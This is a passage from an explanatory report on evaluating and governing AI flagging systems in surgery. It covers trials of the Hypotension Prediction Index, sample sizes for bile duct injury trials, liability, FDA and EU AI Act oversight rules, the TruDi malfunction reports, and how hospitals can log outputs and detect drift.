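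These results do not mean that a model should make the final decision in surgery. Predicting the effect of a dye is a narrow task that radiologists rarely perform, and a later scan can show whether the prediction was correct. A pathologist distinguishing lymphoma from glioblastoma has more training in the task and can ask for more tissue. The study does show why a trial should report accuracy for the AI alone, the clinician alone, and the two together.

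The model also cut the radiologists' average reading time from 45.6 to 30.6 seconds. It raised agreement between them from 0.33 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that increase reflects better answers, but people who see the same AI output can also share its mistakes.

### Early live tests

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues (2022) ran several models during three gallbladder operations in Strasbourg in November 2021. The models recognised the phase of surgery, the instruments and the anatomy, and assessed the critical view of safety (CVS). Despite the paper's title, the models did not assist the surgeons, who did not see the predictions. The main outcome was the number of malfunctions. There were none, but three operations without a malfunction are compatible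 with a true failure rate of up to 63%. The researchers looked at the predictions and described them as high quality, but did not measure their accuracy.

Blood-pressure warnings have much more evidence from live surgery. Mevik, Woldaregay and colleagues, in *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications*, found 19 studies that tested such models prospectively. Eight were randomised trials, and 11 concerned the Hypotension Prediction Index. Few of the models had entered routine use.

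### HYPE and the trials that followed

HYPE, the 60-patient trial of blood-pressure warnings described earlier, took place at one hospital in Amsterdam in 2018 and 2019. Patients in the warning group spent a median of 8.0 minutes with low blood pressure, compared with 32.7 minutes under standard care. The anaesthetists knew which group each patient was in. They received a treatment protocol along with the warnings, so the trial could not show how much of the improvement came from the prediction itself.

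HYPE is now mainly of historical interest because a trial with 15 times as many patients appeared in January 2025, though Ahmed and colleagues still called HYPE the strongest evidence in their review that November. The larger trial, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), assigned 917 patients at 28 hospitals to care guided by the index or to standard care. Moderate or severe kidney injury, which doctors had hoped to prevent by avoiding low blood pressure, occurred in 6.1% of the guided group and 7.0% of the standard-care group. Complications of any kind occurred in 31.9% and 29.7%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

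The trial cannot show why the warnings failed to help, because the team did not collect blood-pressure data during surgery or check whether anaesthetists followed the protocol. The warnings may not have reduced low blood pressure at these hospitals, staff may not have acted on them, or blood pressure may have improved without helping the kidneys. A trial of a flagging layer should record each flag, the response and the next surgical action, so that researchers can identify which step failed if the result is negative.

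*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients. Care guided by the index's warnings shortened the time with low blood pressure by about 20 minutes, but did not significantly reduce kidney injury, complications, deaths or time in hospital. The blood-pressure results had a high risk of bias because staff knew which patients had the warnings. *Year in Review 2025* describes a further trial of 150 patients having lung surgery. Low blood pressure was less frequent with the warnings, but five of the 75 patients in that group had kidney injury, compared with three of 71 under standard care.

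Critics have also questioned whether the index adds much to an ordinary blood-pressure reading. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, note that the reliability of earlier validation studies is disputed. They compared the index with simple pressure thresholds on warning time, missed events and the share of alarms that were true. A trial of surgical flags similarly needs to compare them with a simple alternative, such as a timed reminder to pause.

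False warnings can also lead to unnecessary treatment. In *Hypotension Prediction Index Software Compared with Standard Advanced Haemodynamic Monitoring*, a retrospective study of major aortic surgery, patients monitored with the index spent more time with high blood pressure. Staff may have given fluids or drugs to patients whose pressure would not have fallen. In gallbladder surgery, a false flag could similarly lead a surgeon to switch to a riskier operation unnecessarily.

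### Why injury trials are so large

Major bile duct injuries are so rare that a trial needs thousands of patients to show a reduction. For two groups of equal size, the approximate number of patients in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the injury rates without and with the flags. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial 80% power. Detecting a fall from 0.4% to 0.2% requires 7.84 × 0.00598 / 0.000004, or about 11,700 patients per group. The expected number of injuries is only about 47 in the group without flags and 23 in the group with them.

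| Outcome | Without flags | With flags | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major bile duct injury | 0.4% | 0.2% | 11,700 |
| Major bile duct injury | 0.4% | 0.3% | 54,700 |
| Major bile duct injury | 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |
| Complete CVS | 44% | 54% | 390 |

If surgeons ignored half the flags, so that the injury rate fell only to 0.3%, the trial would need almost five times as many patients.

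If a trial randomizes individual patients, a surgeon who has learned from the flags may also become more careful in operations without them, which would make the groups' results more alike. Randomizing surgeons or hospitals instead can avoid this, but patients of the same surgeon tend to have similar outcomes. When surgeons are randomized, the required number of patients therefore grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per surgeon and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 100 patients per surgeon and a ρ of only 0.01, the trial would need about twice as many patients.

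Ryu and colleagues warn that trials of rare surgical injuries may be too large to be practical, but larger trials of medical AI have succeeded, including a Swedish breast-screening trial described by Sánchez that analysed 105,934 women. Gallbladder removal is common enough for a large trial too. Sonoda and colleagues report that 118,825 patients in Japan had the keyhole operation in 2023, so a trial of 23,400 would need about a fifth of one year's patients there. The main obstacle would be organising enough hospitals.

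### Which substitute outcomes are defensible

Smaller trials have to rely on a substitute outcome that is more common than the injury and should change with it. However, improving the substitute may not help patients. In the HYPE trial, patients spent less time with low blood pressure, but later trials found no benefit to patients. A good substitute is a step in the chain of events between the flag and the injury, and assessors can judge it without knowing whether the surgeon saw a flag. There should also be evidence that improving it reduces harm.

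For gallbladder surgery, the best available outcome measure is probably the share of operations in which the surgeon clips before independent experts consider the critical view of safety (CVS) complete. Experts can judge this from video with the overlay removed. This measure is more closely related to injury than the model's accuracy is, and it reflects whether the surgeon acted on the flag. But nobody has shown how many injuries a given improvement would prevent, so researchers could use it to claim safer practice but not fewer injuries.

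Surgeons' own notes are not a good measure of whether human review improves decisions, because they often record a complete critical view of safety (CVS) that video reviewers reject. The AI's own score is also unsuitable, because surgeons could learn to produce a view that scores well without making the operation safer. The number of flags that surgeons accept is unsuitable too, because they may accept wrong ones.

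Any trial that uses a substitute outcome should also count the harms that flags could cause. In gallbladder surgery, these include bile leaks, partial removals, switches to open surgery and longer operations. If flags made more surgeons stop short of full removal, the rate of unsafe clipping could fall while bile leaks became more common.

Brain surgery offers a better substitute because the final laboratory diagnosis usually arrives within days. Researchers can compare that diagnosis with what the surgeon did and count operations that continued despite lymphoma or stopped too early for glioblastoma. About 430 patients per group would be enough to detect a fall in these errors from 10% to 5%. The trial should still follow patients for new disabilities, repeat operations and survival, because a correct decision about the tumour type can still lead to a harmful resection.

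Early results from the Swedish screening trial showed that AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The researchers then measured a more meaningful outcome, cancers that appeared between screening rounds. They found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which ruled out a substantial increase. A gallbladder trial could likewise measure unsafe clipping in its first several hundred patients, then keep recruiting until it had enough to compare injuries.

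## Responsibility, regulation and monitoring once the system is in use

A hospital that moves a flagging layer from trials into routine use needs to know who is responsible when a flag is missed, ignored or wrong. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for SAGES, write that there is little formal precedent and explain how existing rules on negligence and defective products might apply. Those rules are law, although they vary between countries, but the white paper's account of how courts will apply them to surgical AI is still professional opinion.

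### Who answers for a failed flag

A manufacturer can be liable if it designs the software badly, tests it too little or fails to warn users about known limits. A hospital can be negligent if it adopts an unsuitable system, skips updates or keeps using a system that performs poorly. Contracts complicate this because a supplier may disclaim liability or require the hospital to cover the supplier's losses.

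Courts judge surgeons by the standard of care, meaning the skill and care that a reasonably competent colleague in the same specialty would show. A surgeon can be negligent for following an AI output that such a colleague would have recognised as wrong. Hashimoto and colleagues note that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines and diagnostic software. A pathologist who accepts a flag would presumably be judged against other pathologists in the same way.

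The table applies these principles to four failures. It lists questions a court might ask, and more than one party may have to answer.

| What went wrong | Manufacturer | Hospital | Surgeon or other reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software missed a hazard | Did it test for this hazard and disclose the miss rate? | Did it use the software on suitable patients? | Would a competent colleague have seen the danger anyway? |
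| The flag never arrived | Did the product report failed deliveries? | Did staff test the connection and name a backup? | Did the surgeon go ahead while waiting for a review? |
| The reviewer ignored a correct flag | Did it disclose how many flags are false? | Did the reviewer have enough time and training? | Would a competent colleague have acted on it? |
| A false flag led to a harmful change of plan | Did it warn about this type of error? | Did it track false flags? | Did the surgeon look for other evidence first? |

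Rejecting the AI's advice may not protect a clinician either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public judged imaginary cases that ended badly. Respondents did not blame clinicians any less for rejecting an AI's advice to depart from standard care. Such views could influence a jury, but they are not legal rules.

Professionals disagree about how clear responsibility is. Surgeons in interview studies generally accept final responsibility as "captain of the ship". In a personal viewpoint, *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, the surgeon Jacobs (2026) calls responsibility ambiguous and wants the profession to settle it before patients are harmed. In a working draft for SAGES, *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues say responsibility is also unclear when one company makes the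 device and another writes its software. The same problem would arise if one supplier's flagging layer checked another supplier's model, so the hospital should settle in writing who investigates a failure.

### Reviewers who cannot intervene

Naming a human reviewer can make a system look safe while shifting the blame to someone who had no real chance to act. Guzman and colleagues write that surgical AI guides irreversible actions when there is no time to cross-check a wrong recommendation. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that designers rely on the surgeon's critical oversight even though automation bias can make that oversight fail. A court could still expect the surgeon to have checked the AI's recommendation.

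The concern is weaker when the reviewer controls the pace. A surgeon can usually pause before clipping the cystic duct, and removing the surgeon's responsibility would leave nobody with the authority to stop. The concern is much stronger for a pathologist in another building. If the surgeon will reach the dangerous boundary before the pathologist can finish, the review does more to document oversight for the hospital than to protect the patient. In that case, the hospital should start the review earlier or change the procedure.

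Before naming a reviewer, a hospital can test the arrangement by timing the whole review, from flag to decision, with its own staff. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from a privacy professionals' association, similarly argues that under European law the evidence of oversight is not an organisation chart but a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened.

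### What US rules require

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains which decision-support software counts as a medical device. The guidance is not binding, but the statute it interprets is. Software for clinicians escapes device regulation only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns in signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as written reports and guidelines.
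3. It supports the clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation.

Software that analyses surgical video, tissue slides, DNA sequences or a continuous blood-pressure trace fails the first criterion. A conflict checker that reads only written results would probably also be a device if it flagged conflicts about tumour type during surgery. Although the FDA counts a radiology report as medical information, it considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. One of the FDA's examples is software that uses a radiologist's written findings to decide whether a stroke patient needs a transfer.

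If the FDA regulates such software partly because clinicians lack time to check it, a manufacturer cannot convincingly use the common defence that the clinician's check is the main safeguard.

The guidance does not specify how a regulated flagging layer should work or who should review its flags. The manufacturer must justify that design through the FDA's device process. Guzman and colleagues describe three routes: 510(k) clearance for products substantially equivalent to existing ones, De Novo classification for new products of low to moderate risk, and premarket approval for the highest risk. Their own proposal, which has no legal force, sets stricter tiers for surgery, with randomised trials for the top one. A CVS checker could fit their moderate tier, which includes real-time guidance, or their high tier, which includes AI-guided navigation of critical anatomy.

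A manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to make planned changes to its software without a new FDA submission each time. In the plan, it tells the FDA in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test them, what results it will accept and what risks they bring. A manufacturer that expects to refit the temperature or move the threshold should include those changes in the plan. A hospital that alters a threshold outside the manufacturer's instructions could take on responsibility for the result.

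### What EU rules will require

The EU's AI Act contains explicit rules on human oversight, but they do not yet apply to surgical AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The rules for high-risk AI now start on 2 August 2028 for products covered by EU safety legislation, which the National Law Review says include medical devices. They start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for stand-alone uses such as recruitment. Meanwhile, surgical AI products still have to meet EU medical-device law.

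Systems already in use before the 2028 date come under the new rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030. This could include systems in public hospitals if those hospitals legally count as public authorities. The European Commission can also limit duties under the new rules where medical-device law already imposes equivalent ones, so the details may change.

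The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on oversight. The manufacturer must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate. In a flagging layer, they could work like this:

- **Understand its limits and notice faults.** The reviewer knows which tumours the model was not trained on, and the display shows when the software has stopped.
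- **Stay aware of automation bias.** Training includes wrong outputs given with high confidence.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** The display distinguishes "no problem found" from "safe to cut".
- **Disregard or override it.** The surgeon can reject an output without working through several menus.
- **Stop the system safely.** One command removes the overlay and returns the plain video.

Article 14 concerns how the manufacturer designs the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers the hospital's duties and requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not list time separately, though a reviewer without enough time hardly has the necessary support. The hospital must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that normal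 use presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must tell the supplier and the authorities and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately.

### The TruDi reports

TruDi is a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the software. According to a February 2026 Reuters investigation, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in roughly the system's first three years. After the change, the agency received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

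The later reports describe at least ten people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most cases, TruDi allegedly misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments. In one case fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from the patient's nose, and in another the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed.

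Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system or its AI and the alleged injuries. It said the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims.

The increase from eight reports to at least 100 does not establish an error rate, because nobody has published the number of operations in each period. With 100 later reports, the reporting rate would be unchanged if surgeons had used TruDi in 10,000 operations before the change and 125,000 after it, but more than twelve times higher if they had used it in 10,000 operations in each period. The count is also unreliable because the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, many reports lack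 detail, and publicity can prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored. Other incidents may go unreported.

Even if the increase is real, the AI may not have caused it, since other features or the mix of patients could also have changed. These cases also do not show that a flag would have prevented an injury. Reuters' account does not establish whether the software was uncertain at the time, or whether the surgeon had other evidence that contradicted it.

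A Reuters investigation gives hospitals a reason to do their own monitoring. Reuters found at least 1,401 FDA reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI products. At least 115 of those reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Reuters also reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a key FDA unit had left after cuts in early 2025. Andrew Nixon, a spokesperson for the US Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, told Reuters that the agency holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and continues to recruit.

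### What to record

A hospital can investigate its own failures only if it records what the software did and what people did in response. For the lymphoma example, one record might look like this:

| Item | Example | What it helps explain |
|---|---|---|
| Input quality | Slide in focus, 60% of tissue usable | Whether a poor sample caused the error |
| Model version | Version 3.2, local temperature of 2 | Whether an update changed the result |
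| Probability | 0.9999 raw, 0.99 corrected | Whether the correction worked |
| Threshold | Flag at 0.99 or above | Why the flag appeared |
| Conflicting source | Scan suggests glioblastoma | What the reviewer had to resolve |
| Reviewer's response | Accepted after 1 minute, "lymphoma" after 5 | Whether the review finished in time |
| Next surgical step | Surgeon ended the resection | Whether anyone acted on the review |
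| Outcome | Final laboratory diagnosis of lymphoma | Who was right |

The software should also save the image or video that the reviewer saw, along with the time of each event. Without the times, an investigator cannot tell whether a reviewer ignored a flag or received it after the clip had closed. The hospital needs the same record for cases without a flag, with the reviewer's fields left empty.

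Hospitals will often need to keep logs for longer than six months. The two Texas lawsuits, for example, concern operations in June 2022 and May 2023 and were still in progress when Reuters published its investigation. But the logs contain health data, so the hospital has to set a retention period that also satisfies privacy law.

### Why unflagged cases need review

If a hospital reviews only flagged operations, it can learn how many flags were false but not how many hazards the software missed. Suppose the software flags 60 of 1,000 operations, and experts find a real hazard in 40 of those 60, so two-thirds of the flags were right. The experts then examine a random 94 of the 940 unflagged operations and find three missed hazards. That suggests about 30 in all the unflagged operations, so the software caught only 40 of roughly 70 hazards, or 57%.

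Three cases are too few for a firm estimate. The 95% interval runs from about six to 85 missed hazards, so the software may have caught anywhere from 32% to 87% of hazards. A larger sample would narrow the range. The hospital can also review more of the unflagged cases where it expects errors, such as those with scores just short of the limit or very inflamed tissue, as long as it weights the results to match the full set of cases.

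The experts should review flagged and unflagged cases mixed together, without seeing the software's output. Random samples will still miss most of the rare, serious harms, so the hospital should also review every bile duct injury and every operation in which the final tumour diagnosis contradicts what the surgeon did.

### Detecting drift

A model's performance can worsen without any fault in the software. Guzman and colleagues call this performance drift and attribute it to changes in patients, in clinical workflow or in the data the model receives. A hospital could cause drift by buying new cameras or starting to treat more difficult cases. Guzman and colleagues also write that current regulations give too little guidance on detecting drift.

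Changes in the input are the quickest to detect because nobody has to label the cases. Software can track image quality, out-of-distribution scores and equipment type every day. Changes in the number of flags can be detected nearly as quickly. If the software normally flags 5% of operations, a hospital would see 12 or more flagged in 100 operations by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Having none flagged would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time, and could mean that the detector has failed.

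A lower threshold for investigating produces more false alarms. A hospital that does 100 such operations a month and investigates whenever it sees 12 or more flags would start a needless investigation about once in 19 years. With a threshold of 10, it would do so about once in three years, which seems reasonable in exchange for noticing a problem sooner.

These checks can detect a change, but finding out whether the model is now wrong more often requires labelled outcomes. For tumour types, the final laboratory diagnosis provides the label. If the model gives its diagnosis a probability of 0.99 for each of 200 patients, about two diagnoses should be wrong, and seven or more would be wrong by chance less than 1% of the time. For gallbladder surgery, experts have to rate a sample of videos, so this check might happen every few months.

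Software updates need a separate test. The hospital can keep a fixed set of cases and run them through every new version before surgeons use it. Any difference in the results must come from the software, since the cases have not changed.

### Recalibrating, changing the threshold or withdrawing

The right response depends on what has gone wrong:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Probabilities are consistently too high or low, but the model still ranks cases well | Recalibrate on recent local cases, then set the threshold again |
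| Probabilities are accurate, but the flags miss too many errors or overwhelm reviewers | Change the threshold |
| The model ranks cases less well, or makes a new kind of error | Suspend it until the manufacturer retrains or replaces it |
| Flags fail to arrive, the version changes without notice, or an injury may be linked to the system | Suspend it at once and investigate |
| Errors stay above the agreed limit after a correction | Withdraw it |

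After recalibrating or moving the threshold, the hospital has to test the result on cases that weren't used to make the change. It shouldn't raise a threshold merely because reviewers complain about flags, since the extra flags may be the first sign of drift. In Europe, retraining an older system after the 2028 date could count as a significant design change and bring the system under the AI Act.

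The team should set limits on the system's errors before it goes live and anyone depends on it. Suppose the team accepts false confirmations in no more than 10% of incomplete views, and reviewers then find 12 in 60 such views, a rate of 20%. A system with a true rate of 10% would produce 12 or more only about 1.5% of the time, so this result is enough to suspend the system. Although the hospital needs strong evidence to start using a system, reasonable doubt should be enough to stop, because patients could be harmed while the hospital waits for proof.

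Suspending only the flagging layer can increase the risk, because surgeons still see the tumour model's output of 0.99 but nobody checks it. The hospital should normally switch off the predictions too and return to its usual practice, including the pause before clipping.

Any surgeon should be able to switch the system off during an operation, but a named person needs the authority to suspend it across the hospital. Hashimoto and colleagues recommend a governance committee that includes clinicians, patients and AI specialists, along with a chief health AI officer who monitors every clinical AI system and phases out those that underperform. Small hospitals may not have enough staff or cases for this, so Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that these hospitals work with specialty societies, whose shared databases could reveal drift that no single hospital would notice.
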